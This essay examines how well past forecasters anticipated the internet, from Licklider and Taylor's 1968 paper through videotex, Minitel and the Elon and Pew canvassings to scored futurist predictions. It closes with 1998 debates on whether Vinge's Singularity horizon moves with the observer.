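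Licklider and Taylor predicted remarkably well how people would use the network. They expected people to form communities based on shared interests rather than location, link files instead of sending letters, consult encyclopedias and investment advice online, and rely on a program called OLIVER to handle minor matters for them. History of Information's *Licklider & Taylor Describe Features of the Future ARPANET* counts OLIVER among the clearest early descriptions of a computerized personal assistant.

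Licklider and Taylor estimated that an hour of communication through a computer cost about $16, of which $5 was for processing. The price of processing had fallen by half or more every two years for two decades, and three more halvings in six years would bring the $5 down to about 63 cents. This baseline forecast assumed that the trend would continue, and computing did keep getting cheaper for much longer than six years. But the price of transmission was falling so slowly that they expected transmission to become the largest cost, and they called this the strongest damper on their hopes.

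"The Computer as a Communication Device" (1968) estimated that the first networks would take at least two years to become significantly active, and that working systems might reach critical size in as little as six years "if everyone got ...". ARPA's network, the ARPANET, connected its first four sites in 1969, so the two-year estimate was roughly right for researchers, but the general public had to wait until the 1990s. The paper was partly right about how the network would work. It described small computers passing messages between large ones, much as the ARPANET's did, but it expected people to use terminals attached to large shared machines, and most people eventually went online with their own computers.

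Licklider and Taylor asked whether being on line would be "a privilege or a right", and warned that a network open only to a favoured few would widen differences in intellectual opportunity. They also expected that people would seldom travel purely for business, which was wrong for at least the next fifty years. They closed by joking that unemployment would vanish because everyone would be busy debugging the network's software.

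Their position partly explains this success. Taylor's office was about to pay for the network, and its plans already included 14 computers, which gave them an advantage over outsiders making the same prediction.

In the early 1960s Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, proposed what we now call packet switching, and some of the best-informed people in communications thought it unsound. In packet switching, a computer cuts a message into short blocks, each carrying an address. Small computers pass the blocks along whatever lines are free, and the receiving end puts them back together. Telephone exchanges of the time instead reserved a whole circuit for each call. Baran later recalled that engineers at AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, told him his scheme could not work. Lawrence Roberts, who led the building of the ARPANET, remembered communications professionals reacting angrily.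 In the early 1970s AT&T declined to take over the ARPANET.

These doubters were wrong about the carrier, though they knew more about telephone networks than almost anyone. Some of their resistance was probably commercial, since a company with a monopoly on circuits had little reason to welcome a method that needed fewer of them. Licklider and Taylor had noticed the same mismatch from the computing side. Telephone companies set up a channel for at least a minute, whereas someone at a terminal needed it in short bursts. They also warned of "powerful legal and administrative obstacles" to combining computing with communications.

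No simple statement about what "the experts" foresaw would be accurate here, because two groups of specialists considered the same proposal in the same decade and only one of them built it.

### Home services in the 1970s

Baran later helped found the Institute for the Future (IFTF), a forecasting organization in California. IFTF's *Forecasting the Internet* describes his 1971 report, based on an ARPA grant, which listed services that high-capacity lines might bring into the home. Boing Boing's *Prophecies of the Internet, 1971* reproduces several of the 30 entries, including a newspaper whose contents each reader has chosen in advance and a video library of plays and films. A person looking for a Japanese restaurant could see menus and prices and reserve a table. Library users could browse with help from a "librarian computer" and have a book transmitted to the house. IFTF also lists shopping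 and banking.

Baran seems to have started from things that people already did and asked which of them could be done over a wire. This is a good way to find functions, because the wish to read the news or see a film changes slowly, but it is less good at finding activities that nobody does yet. One reader of Boing Boing noticed that the person in Baran's list only receives information and never makes anything for others to see. Another thought the list conservative, and said it is fairly easy to predict the uses of an emerging technology but hard to predict how it will affect everything else.

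The list is also less accurate about the transmission medium than its admirers suggest. IFTF equates Baran's "broadband telecommunication" with the internet, but in 1971 "broadband" mostly suggested television cables with a return channel, and the library entry relies on facsimile copies and slow-scan video. On timing, IFTF lists a related study by Baran of the potential demand for two-way home services between 1970 and 1990, but most of these services became common in American homes only after 1990.

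The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit engineering organization, also took the subject seriously. In the same year, it was writing trial assessments of new technologies for the White House science office. According to MITRE's *A Technology Assessment Methodology* (1971), the contract covered car emissions, industrial enzymes, sea farming and water pollution. MITRE added a fifth study, on computer and communications networks, at its own expense.

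*The Network Nation* (1978), by the sociologist Starr Roxanne Hiltz and the computer scientist Murray Turoff, supplied much of what was missing from Baran's list. Turoff came to the subject through the Delphi method, and Sackman mentions him as an advocate of using it more generally to help people in different places communicate and solve problems together. Experts who can answer questionnaires by post can also answer them through a computer, and they can then use the computer to talk to one another. Hiltz and Turoff called this computerized conferencing, and they could observe people using it on early systems.

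They predicted that most organizations would use computer conferencing heavily by the mid-1980s, and that by the mid-1990s it would be as widespread as the telephone was when they wrote. They expected it to take time away from television and to help disadvantaged people make social connections. They correctly foresaw what it would be used for, including that users would write the content themselves, which Baran's list left out. But their dates were too early, the second by perhaps fifteen or twenty years. In 1995, only 14% of US adults had internet access, while nearly every household had a telephone.

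### The 1982 report on teletext and videotex

In 1982 John Tydeman, Hubert Lipinski and colleagues at IFTF published a book-length report, *Teletext and Videotex in the United States*. Teletext sent pages of text one way, to television sets. Videotex was two-way, ran over telephone lines or cable, and used a television or a special terminal. The institute had been holding workshops on both since 1979, and Britain already had a public videotex service.

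Pew Research Center's *32 years ago, experts foresaw much of today's digital world* compares the report's forecasts with what happened. The report predicted fairly widespread use by 1998. The service might not be in every home, but "it is probably in a neighbor's home". People would use it to send messages, find information, shop, monitor things remotely and do basic computing. In 1998 about a quarter of Americans were online, and they did roughly these things there.

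The date's accuracy is hard to judge because "probably in a neighbor's home" is vague. If a quarter of households had a service, scattered at random, the chance that at least one of two next-door neighbours had it would be 1 − 0.75², or 44%. With six neighbours it would be 82%. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on how many houses count as neighbouring, though it was clearly much closer than a forecast that 2% or 90% of people would be online.

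Many of the predicted social effects are familiar too. The authors expected programmers, analysts and other people who produce information to work increasingly from home, at hours they chose. Householders would receive news only on subjects that interested them, and publishers would no longer need to cover a range of subjects or be objective. Home banking would make branches less important and favour large national banks. The systems that brought services into homes would also send out information about the occupants' preferences and behaviour. People would form ties with others who shared their interests, and their ties with traditional peer groups might weaken.

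Some of these changes came well after 1998. Home working remained a minority practice in the United States until the pandemic of 2020, and music and films on demand spread in the 2000s and 2010s. Other predictions failed. The report predicted regular electronic referenda and networks of voters backing perhaps hundreds of slates of candidates, which might end the two-party system. When Pew Research Center reviewed the report in 2014, it listed automatic grocery shopping among the predictions that had missed or had yet to become common. Standing orders for household goods are now ordinary, so the report's apparent accuracy depends partly on when it is assessed.

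The forecast was wrong about the carrier. Teletext and videotex never caught on in the United States, mainly because of slow speeds and a lack of common standards, according to Pew. The newspaper company Knight-Ridder opened a videotex service called Viewtron in Florida in 1983 and closed it in 1986 after losing about $50 million.

There were reasons to expect television to win over home computers. Almost every American home had a television, while in 1984 only about 8% had a computer. The ARPANET had fewer than 300 host computers in 1982, mostly at universities, government agencies and the military. But there was also evidence in favor of home computers. CompuServe had been selling an on-line service to people who connected their home computers by telephone since 1979, and the price of computing had been falling for decades. A forecaster could reasonably have given home computers a substantial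 chance, so the unpredictability here looks more subjective than structural. It would have been much harder to predict that the ARPANET's technology in particular would carry nearly everything.

### Minitel

Videotex failed in America but succeeded in France for a generation. In 1978 Simon Nora and Alain Minc, two senior French officials, told their president that computers and telecommunications would merge and transform society, and that the state should lead the change. In 1982 the telephone administration began to offer subscribers a small videotex terminal, the Minitel, free of charge. Its basic purpose was to replace the paper telephone directory. By 1990 there were more than five million terminals, and people used them to book trains, check bank accounts, order goods and chat with strangers. The network closed in 2012.

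Minitel was also slow, which makes it harder to blame slow speeds for the American failure. It received 1,200 bits a second, enough to fill a screen with text in several seconds, and sent only 75. But France had a telephone monopoly that imposed one standard, gave away the equipment and collected payment for thousands of independent services through the telephone bill. The success of videotex thus depended on policy, which an engineer could not have predicted from the equipment. The IFTF forecast would have been right about the carrier in a country with a different telephone company, at least until the web replaced it.

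The French planners did not foresee that people would use Minitel to chat. Chat grew out of an experimental service in Strasbourg, where users found a way to send one another messages, and it became one of Minitel's most popular and lucrative uses. The ARPANET's planners had also meant it mainly for sharing computers, but its users soon came to use it heavily for electronic mail. Licklider and Taylor had put communication between people at the centre of their forecast, so this use was foreseeable, but people who designed systems to deliver information tended to overlook it.

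### How far ahead contemporaries thought they could see

None of these forecasters claimed a clear view of the distant future. Licklider told his colleagues that he felt the purpose of their meeting "intuitively" but could not yet see its structure. In a 1965 book, he repeated the maxim that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten.

Gordon and Helmer thought that projecting recent trends usually gave fairly reliable results five to ten years ahead, and that beyond this forecasters had to rely more and more on intuition. Their panellists disagreed more about the dates of more distant events. When the median panellist expected an event in x years, the middle half of the answers ran on average from about two thirds of x to five thirds of x. For a median date of 2000, 36 years away, that range was 1988 to 2024. The panellists also gave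 dates by which they were 90% confident of an event, and these were typically 1.8 times as far away as the dates at which they gave it even odds. If they gave an invention even odds by 1979, they would be 90% confident of it only by 1991.

The two researchers accepted that their study could not discover unexpected breakthroughs and could only narrow down the dates of developments that people could already extrapolate from the present. The record on networking mostly fits this description. Forecasters did well at predicting services that already existed in some other form, but worse at predicting the equipment that would deliver them.

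Gordon and Helmer also considered whether announcing a forecast would change the outcome. This matters for networks, which people build and join partly because they expect others to do the same. Suppose that announcing a probability x makes the true probability f(x). An honest forecaster must then announce an x for which f(x) = x. For example, if the true probability is 20% plus half of whatever she announces, she should announce 40%, since 20% plus half of 40% is 40%. They argued that such a value always exists, so a forecast can influence events and still be accurate. This removes a logical objection to forecasting, but nobody knew what f was for computer networks.

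### Reading the record with hindsight

People remember these documents because parts of them came true. One admirer on Boing Boing scored Baran's list 30 out of 30, giving him credit for home facsimile and overlooking what he left out. A commenter on The Morning Paper thought that Edmund Berkeley, who also wrote about computers, was better known and more influential than Bush at the time, but that Bush has become the one people cite.

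Selecting only the successful forecasts afterwards can make guesswork look like foresight. If a hundred forecasters each picked one of ten possible carriers at random, about ten would be right, and a reader who saw only those ten would conclude that the future had been easy to predict. Counting the failures as well corrects for this, and later researchers such as Ithiel de Sola Pool tried to do so systematically.

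Even the documents discussed here contain many failed forecasts. Gordon and Helmer's summary of their panels' expectations for 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon, completed crewed flights past Mars and Venus, and automatic translating machines that improved communication worldwide. Their population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. Gordon and Helmer noted that extending past growth gave a higher figure, so the experts had adjusted that figure in the wrong direction. Licklider wrote in 1960 that a machine able to recognize 2,000 spoken words might be about five years away, but as late as 1976 one of the best systems handled only about a thousand.

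These forecasts, though selected, refute the claim that no contemporary foresaw home banking, on-line communities or the loss of privacy. Several informed people described some of the social effects of networks decades ahead, which answers the argument that those effects were unforeseeable because everyone was puzzled by them. But selected examples cannot show that informed people in general forecast well, or that someone reading all the forecasts in 1982 could have picked out the good ones.

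In the table, "yes" means the forecast matches the main outline of what later happened, "partly" means a substantial piece was missing or wrong, and a dash means the forecaster said little or nothing on the point.

| Forecast | Function | Carrier | Date | Social effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, 1945 | Partly: linked documents, but no network | No: microfilm in a desk | – | – |
| Leinster, 1946 (fiction) | Yes: search, video calls, programmes on demand | Yes: home screens with keys, linked data stores | – | Yes: loss of privacy, dangerous information |
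| Licklider, 1963 | Partly: programs and data shared by researchers | Yes: linked computers | – | – |
| Gordon and Helmer, 1964 | Partly: data stores and credit checks, but no messages | Partly: links from shops to banks, but newspapers by facsimile | Partly: good for legal searches and credit checks | – |
| Licklider and Taylor, 1968 | Yes: messages, shared files, communities of interest | Partly: linked computers, but terminals on shared machines | Partly: right for researchers, too early for wider use | Partly: unequal access, but business travel continued |
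| Baran, 1971 | Partly: news, films, shopping, banking, but nothing made by users | Partly: high-capacity lines, but facsimile copies | No: too early | – |
| Hiltz and Turoff, 1978 | Yes: written discussion in groups | Yes: computers linked by telephone lines | No: perhaps 15–20 years early | Partly: less television, new social ties |
| Tydeman, Lipinski and colleagues, 1982 | Yes: messages, information, shopping, banking | No in the US: teletext and videotex | Yes, roughly, for overall use by 1998 | Partly: home working, privacy, divided media, but no end to two-party politics |

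## Scoring the forecasts of the internet

The Early 1990s Predictions Database at Elon University in North Carolina is the largest collection of internet forecasts that includes both good and bad ones. It holds more than 4,200 statements about the future of computer networks, made by about 1,000 people between 1990 and 1995. The university has not scored them as right or wrong, and the studies that do score forecasts mostly cover technology in general.

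### Elon's database and Book's study

Janna Anderson, a professor at Elon University, compiled the database in 2003 with the help of 65 undergraduates. According to the university, the team spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities" of the early 1990s, then eight months searching for their names in newspaper archives, search engines and more than 40 books. They kept every prediction they found, including those by people not on the list, and ended up with predictions from about 1,000 people and nearly 500 publications.

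The statements cover telecommuting, online gambling, viruses, addiction and surveillance, so by 1995 people had publicly raised many of the effects that are now familiar. On some questions the statements lean clearly one way. Elon University reports, for example, that most of those who discussed malicious attacks on the network expected them. Those who played down the danger tended to oppose government regulation, such as a scheme that would have let officials obtain the keys to encrypted messages, so their politics may have shaped their forecasts.

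The database can show that somebody expected a development before 1996, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people did, because it is not a random sample. The team started from people who were still considered internet personalities in 2003, when everyone knew that the internet had succeeded. Prolific authors such as Bill Gates and Nicholas Negroponte, the director of MIT's Media Lab, are overrepresented. The database omits engineers who never published their expectations and the many Americans who had not yet heard of the internet. According to Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database*, the team also dropped statements without a clear date, and many of the rest come from reporters who may have misquoted the speaker.

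Selection of this kind can greatly distort a score. Suppose that 30% of all forecasts came true, and that a true one was three times as likely to get into the collection because people kept quoting it. Every 1,000 forecasts would include 300 true ones and 700 false ones, so the true share of the collection would be (3 × 300)/(3 × 300 + 700), or 56%. But people also enjoy quoting spectacular failures, and the database contains some of the best known. Without knowing which tendency was stronger, one cannot tell whether the sample overstates or understates how often forecasts came true.

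A year before the database, Constance Book (2002), also at Elon, published a smaller study, *Forecasting the Internet: A Retrospective Technology Assessment*. Book and her students searched a newspaper archive for "Internet" and similar terms together with "predict" or "forecast". They concentrated on *The New York Times* and *Wired* between 1993 and 1995, and added some other periodicals and Negroponte's book *Being Digital*. They collected 244 statements. According to Elon University's *The Evolution of Imagining the Internet*, none of these went into the later database.

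Book followed a study of the telephone that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool had published in 1983. Pool had gathered 186 predictions from a span of 65 years and sorted them into four types:

- people will use the telephone in a certain way;
- people will use it in a certain way, and this will change society in a certain way;
- wide use of it will change society in a certain way;
- anything else.

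Book's students sorted the internet statements by the same scheme and agreed with one another in 89–100% of cases. The proportions did not differ significantly from Pool's, though the internet statements tended to be more about uses and less about changes in society as a whole.

Pool had also found that the best forecasts came from people who considered both the technology and the market for it. The idea that the telephone would defeat crime, for example, came from journalists and reformers, not from the telephone's developers or experts on law enforcement.

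Book did not grade the internet statements because most were too vague. Many gave no date beyond "in the years ahead". Negroponte predicted that people would use software agents to search the web and assemble a personal newspaper. Some people have done that, but he did not say how many would have to do it for the prediction to count as true.

A few of Book's forecasters did give numbers. In 1992 Vinton Cerf, who co-designed the internet's protocols, expected 100 million users in the United States by the end of the decade and tens of millions more abroad. Two years later he expected 300 million worldwide. Negroponte guessed one billion by 2000. By later estimates, about 280 million people were online at the end of 1999, roughly 100 million of them American, and about 400 million at the end of 2000. Cerf was therefore right about the United States, but his first forecast for other countries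 was too low. His later worldwide forecast was close. Negroponte's guess was more than double the estimate for the end of 2000.

Cerf also beat an obvious baseline, the popular rule of thumb that the number of internet users doubled every year. The internet had about 25 million users at the end of 1994, so five more doublings would have brought it to 25 × 2⁵ = 800 million by the end of 1999. One famous engineer's success is weak evidence about forecasters in general, but it shows that someone in 1994 could do better than extend the trend.

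### Eight trends for 2020

In 2004 Elon University and the Pew Research Center began asking experts what they expected. This removes one kind of selection, because the answers are recorded before anyone knows the outcome. Vogels, Rainie and Anderson (2020), in *Predicting the Internet*, reviewed eight trends from four of these canvassings, which had asked about life in 2020. The last column of the table is a rough judgement based partly on their review.

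| Expectation for 2020 | Asked in | Experts' vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The internet has enhanced human intelligence | 2009–10 | 81% agreed | Unclear: easier access to information, but signs of harm to attention |
| Institutions are much more efficient and responsive | 2009–10 | 72% agreed | Mixed |
| English has displaced some languages online | 2011 | 57% disagreed | The majority was right |
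| Social tolerance has advanced greatly | 2007–08 | 56% disagreed | The majority was probably right |
| Few lines divide work from personal time, "and that's OK" | 2007–08 | 56% agreed | Right about the lines, open about the "OK" |
| Anyone anywhere has very cheap mobile access | 2005–06 | 56% agreed | Partly: about 40% of people were still offline |
| Technology firms protect users from governments | 2011 | 51% agreed | Mixed: some firms worked with repressive governments |
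| Virtual and augmented reality are widespread | 2005–08 | No single figure | Less widespread than some expected |

(Vogels and colleagues' summary dates the vote on institutions to 2005–06. Their own list of questions puts it in 2009–10, as does the news release.)

In that release, Elon University's *Digital Life 2020* (2020), Lee Rainie of Pew called most of the predictions "striking in their accuracy". The votes only weakly support this. Five of the seven were between 51% and 57%, and when experts split almost evenly, some will be right whatever happens. The reviewers then interviewed several of those who were right. The experts agreed strongly on only two questions, and both times they chose the hopeful answer, which did not clearly come true. They were also volunteers, different people answered in different years, and the reviewers picked the eight trends. With so few questions, the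 experts' record on social effects could be decent or poor.

### What Stoll and Metcalfe knew

On 27 February 1995 *Newsweek* printed a column by Clifford Stoll, an astronomer famous for tracking down a ring of hackers. Stoll dismissed the idea that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. He wrote that no online database would replace the daily newspaper and that no computer network would change the way government works. The 1995 Blog's *‘The Internet? Bah!’* (2015) lists more failed predictions from the book he published that spring. He did not believe his telephone would merge with his computer, thought video on demand would remain a dream, and expected the high cost of finding things out about people to protect their privacy.

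Stoll knew the technology. In *Reality Check*, an interview for the magazine *Maclean's* (Chidley, 1995), he said he had got his first modem in 1971 and had been connected ever since. Much of his column describes the internet of 1995 accurately. He had spent 15 minutes looking for the date of the Battle of Trafalgar and found a schoolchild's biography, a broken computer game and a picture of a London monument. He also complained of harassment and anonymous threats, a complaint few people would now dispute. In the interview he correctly predicted that within ten years somebody would find a way to charge for information online.

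He mistakenly treated the state of the network as a guide to its future. He asked why his local mall did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. A month has about sixty half-days, so one mall was taking in at least sixty times as much as the internet. But this comparison didn't measure the rate of growth, which was what mattered. If online trade doubled every year, it would overtake that mall in six years and a thousand such malls in sixteen.

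Stoll could have found better evidence at the time. He wrote that there was no trustworthy way to send money over the internet, but the previous August *The New York Times* had reported the sale of a compact disc to a customer who sent his card number in encrypted form. Amazon began selling books a few months after the column appeared. Stoll also quoted Negroponte's opposite forecast to make fun of it, so he knew another well-informed person disagreed. He later explained that he had been trying to counter a tide of commentary that said the internet would solve everyone's problems.

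Robert Metcalfe knew even more about networks. He had developed Ethernet, the standard way of connecting computers in an office, and founded 3Com. In December 1995 he wrote in the trade paper *InfoWorld* that the internet would "go spectacularly supernova and in 1996 catastrophically collapse", according to Elon University's entry on the column. One of his eleven reasons was capacity. Elon University quotes him as saying that the network was already overloaded at times, that its protocols handled overload badly, and that customers who paid a flat rate would never finance the new lines it needed. He repeated the forecast in a March 1996 column, which Khare (1996) forwarded to a mailing list in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory*. This time he cited an analyst who expected the internet to go from "intoxication" to "hangover". Metcalfe was a director of the market research firm where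 the analyst worked.

The worry about overload had a basis. In 1986, congestion on part of the early internet cut the speed of one short link by a factor of about 800. Engineers then changed the protocol so that computers send less data when the network is busy.

The internet did not collapse in 1996, and the following April Metcalfe put his column predicting the collapse in a blender and ate it in front of about a thousand people. In *Eating My Collapse Column*, Metcalfe (1997) told network engineers that he had been wrong because there had been no "gigalapse", meaning a single outage in which users lose a billion user-hours. In the largest outage, at the online service AOL in August 1996, they lost 118 million. AOL had roughly six million subscribers and was down for about 19 hours, so he seems to have counted every subscriber as losing every hour of the outage. With perhaps 60 million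 internet users in the world, the entire network would have had to fail for about 17 hours to cause a gigalapse.

The engineers' answers on Metcalfe's thread are good evidence of what he had not known. Metcalfe thought they had been lucky. Paul Vixie replied that Metcalfe had just been wrong and had no idea how closely the providers cooperated or how capacity and demand adjusted to each other. Vixie added that designing a network product and running a network service are different skills, and that most people who excel at one do not excel at the other. Scott Bradner (1997), who had argued with Metcalfe throughout 1996, made the simpler objection in *Was Bob a year too early?* that the internet is a collection of many providers, so serious trouble at one or several of them is not a collapse of the whole.

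In both cases, other people had the missing knowledge and drew the right conclusion from it before the outcome was known, so the unpredictability was subjective.

### Lists that somebody has scored

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute, published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002, *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*) had eight technologists and futurists rate each item. The scale ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for "What were they thinking?" (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% of the items averaged 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. Cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business were among the best rated, and human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives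 were among the worst.

Albright then divided the list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or fewer in every other field. He asks whether a steady trend such as Moore's law made computing easier to predict than other fields. It may have, but the forecasts in computers and communication may also have been safer, since many large firms already had computers in 1967. Scoring the items on a list also can't account for what the list leaves out.

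Muehlhauser thinks that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, and he takes this to mean that they expected about that share to come true. If they gave every item a probability of 90% and 45% came true, their average squared error was

$$0.45 \times (1-0.9)^2 + 0.55 \times (0-0.9)^2 = 0.45$$

Someone who gave all hundred forecasts a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, which is much better. On computers and communication alone, the pair would have scored 0.17, better than 0.25. Albright had no forecasts by other experts of 1967 to compare with theirs, so it is hard to say how much foresight the 0.17 reflects.

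Arb Research, a consulting firm, scored the predictions of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, wanted forecasters who had not become famous by being right, and chose these three because they are known as the "Big Three" of science fiction. Arb used only their essays, nonfiction books and interviews. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, Karnofsky reports the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. The table leaves out ambiguous cases. Its column on effects is the total minus the predictions about what technology could do.

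| Author | All predictions | What technology can do | Effects on the economy or culture | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 right (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

All three were less accurate about effects than about the technology itself, with combined accuracy of 35% and 51% respectively. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) found the same pattern in earlier American predictions. This supports the suspicion that a technology's social consequences are harder to predict than the technology itself, though 35% accuracy is far from total failure.

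Karnofsky considers the overall record "fine", but admits he has no benchmark. Arb's scorers did rate how far each prediction departed from the conventional wisdom of its day, and the last column covers those rated 4 or 5 out of 5. But the scorers worked decades later, and now that everybody has a telephone with a screen, it takes some effort to remember that one was hard to imagine in 1964.

Scorers can disagree widely even about the same list of predictions. Peter Diamandis put the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 86%, based on a list of 147 predictions on Wikipedia. Dan Luu, a programmer, checked that list and got 7%. Luu judges well-known futurists in general just as harshly, but he says he picked his examples of good forecasters from memory, which may have biased the comparison.

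The score also depends on when the forecasts are marked. On Metcalfe's thread, the engineer Kent England gave the 1995 column's predictions four out of ten. He credited the prediction that internet users would drift back to television, although he said it did not seem to be true. He gave no credit for the predictions of serious security breaches and well-publicized privacy violations, because neither had happened and he did not think they would. A scorer ten years later would have credited both.

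People can even misremember what a forecaster said. The Hustle's *Newsweek in 1995* states that Stoll predicted the internet would die after 1996, and attributes to him a sentence about hardware and software reaching their peak in the mid-1990s. Neither claim appears in his column, which the page reprints in full, and the first sounds more like Metcalfe.

### Three signs of a structural limit

Three patterns in the record would suggest a structural limit on forecasting, which low scores alone cannot show. The best-informed forecasters would do no better than the least informed, errors would fall in both directions rather than mostly in one, and the lead times over which forecasts are useful would shrink over the years.

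If the evidence needed for a good forecast did not exist, people who had studied the subject would have no advantage. Wise's results were close to this, with accuracy at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular field. Book cites a later study in which high-school seniors were as likely as industry experts and academics to anticipate a technology's success.

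Experts can also fail to beat amateurs because they know the wrong things. Whether people will buy a device depends on its price and their habits, and an expert on circuits may know no more about these than a seventeen-year-old. This would fit Pool's finding about forecasters who combined technical and market analysis, and Vixie's about the two kinds of engineering. Luu also found that the relatively accurate predictors knew their subjects deeply. If some identifiable kind of knowledge helped, at least part of the unpredictability was subjective.

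Nobody has properly compared experts' forecasts of the internet with laypeople's. Stoll and Metcalfe were among the best-informed people in the country and did worse than a reader who simply expected growth to continue, but Cerf was just as well informed and did better. The Elon database cannot show whether expertise helped, because its forecasts are not scored and nearly everyone in it knew a good deal about networks. A fair test would have asked engineers and shopkeepers in 1990 the same questions about what would happen by given dates.

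Forecast errors that consistently run in one direction are a sign of bad method rather than of a limit on what can be predicted, provided that people could have noticed the pattern in time. Suppose three forecasts of when a service will become common are 10, 15 and 20 years too early. A forecaster who notices this can add 15 years to the next estimate, and if the pattern holds, the error will be at most five years. If one forecast were 15 years too early, one correct and one 15 years too late, no such correction would help.

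Many technology forecasts are biased. In *The future is not what it used to be*, Kay (1998) looked at Kahn and Wiener's work and concluded that people in the 1960s who projected the past pace of change would have expected far more than happened in materials, transport, drugs and ways of life, and too little only in electronics. By 1976, Wise had published his finding that forecasts had a low success rate, so forecasters in the 1990s had some warning against confidence.

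Among the internet forecasts of the 1990s, Negroponte's number was far too high, while Stoll and Metcalfe expected far too little. This scatter could come from mixing two groups with consistent but opposite biases. If enthusiasts always predicted changes ten years too early and sceptics ten years too late, the average error would be zero, but a reader who knew which group a forecaster belonged to could correct every forecast. Checking for this would require many dated forecasts from each group, and Book found that most forecasters avoided dates.

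The social effects are harder to judge. Jamais Cascio, one of the experts Vogels and colleagues re-interviewed, said that he and other futurists had entirely missed the internet's effect on emotion. Nicholas Carr was stunned by how fast social media had changed people's habits, while Stephen Downes was surprised by how slowly organizations had changed. These errors may have no pattern, or forecasters may tend to underestimate changes in people and overestimate changes in institutions, but three interviews are too few to show which.

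**Lead times shrink.** Since a Singularity needs an onset, forecasters should lose sight of things that earlier forecasters could see at the same distance.

In 1967, Kahn and Wiener made forecasts about computing 33 years ahead, and about 80% of them were right. Around 2010, the experts whom Elon University and Pew consulted were often divided almost evenly about a date ten years ahead. Harder questions alone could account for the difference. Kahn and Wiener were forecasting whether businesses would use computers, while the later experts were forecasting whether the internet would make people wiser or more tolerant.

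Karnofsky's figures for Kurzweil have a similar problem. Of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, those about 2009 were about half right, and those about 2019 were wrong nearly three times as often as right. Accuracy fell with distance, as it does in weather forecasting, but because he made both sets in the same year, they don't show whether the range of reliable forecasting was changing. Arb's collection covers several decades, but most of its predictions had no clear date. For these, Arb usually used the average lead time of the same forecaster's dated predictions, which makes the data unsuitable for measuring how lead times changed.

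Detecting a shrinking horizon would require asking the same measurable question every few years, such as how many people will be online in ten years, and comparing each set of answers with the baseline. The Elon and Pew canvassings come closest to this, but their questions changed between rounds, and they began only in 2004, when most American adults were already online.

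## Does the point of unpredictability move with the observer?

A Singularity has to begin at some point, so the distance people can see into the future would have to shrink as that point approached. Several of Vinge's critics doubted that it would. They thought that every generation can see some distance ahead, and that the limit moves forward with each generation. In that case people would never reach a Singularity, just as a ship never reaches the horizon.

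### The 1998 exchanges

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea, and an argument followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. One commentator, the futurist Alexander Chislenko, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "Singularity". He wrote that a horizon implies an observer, and that people can come to it at many different points without ever determining its position. Whoever makes a prediction estimates particular quantities for a particular time ahead, so calling the future unpredictable means little without saying for whom.

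Chislenko thought most people had never tried to understand how modern civilization develops. For them, he wrote, "this Singularity point has already arrived", and the future would look about equally confusing whether change sped up or slowed down. He expected change to outpace unaided individuals, but thought research organizations might build better and better models and predict the whole system more accurately than anyone had before. If so, the unpredictability most people experience would be subjective.

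Chislenko also explained why people keep expecting an explosion. Forecasters first watched population, then energy use, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed, moving on whenever growth slowed. He suspected that whatever is about to peak attracts the most attention, so all of history seems to have been preparing for it. He recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

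The roboticist Hans Moravec had raised a different objection in 1982, after Vinge used the word "singularity" on a panel at Carnegie Mellon University. In a 2008 interview published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge recalled that Moravec agreed with everything except the word. Moravec said the transition would be smooth for a participant, and added, "I intend to ride that curve". If people's minds improve as fast as their technology, the future need not become any harder for them to understand. Vinge accepted in the interview that his claims about unintelligibility might then be moot.

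Vinge had been more reluctant in 1998. He agreed then that someone who became more than human would see a horizon, but he kept his own term because "horizon" suggests that the same person is there before and after. A child in some sense contains the four-cell embryo it grew from, but Vinge thought "horizon" was a poor description of so large a change. Moravec's reply also covers only people who enhance themselves as the technology advances. Vinge's strong claim is about those who still watch from outside because they refuse enhancement or cannot afford it.

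In July 1998, Damien Sullivan pointed out in *Re: The Singularity* that people in 1798 could not predict what 1898 would be like, and that people in 1898 did no better with 1998. He distinguished being unable to predict the future from being unable to imagine possibilities at all, which was what worried Vinge as a novelist. Sullivan thought people could go on imagining them, and gave the example of Benjamin Franklin, who had thought of preserving the dead for later revival.

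Sullivan's two-century example is weaker evidence for a moving horizon than it looks. Forecasters in 1798 and 1898 could both have failed to predict life a hundred years later, even if the first group could predict forty years ahead and the second only ten.

Another list member, Michael Lorrey, stated the moving-horizon view most bluntly. He wrote that the Singularity is "ALWAYS in the future" because people who advance along the curve also see further up it, and still think of themselves as ordinary humans. He believed that internet civilization was already superhumanly incomprehensible to some people alive in 1998. In *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds*, den Otter (1998) replied that creating a superintelligence would be a real event on a fixed date, perhaps thirty years away. He added that people separated by a large gap in knowledge still belong to one species, whereas a superintelligence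 would be like an alien form of life.

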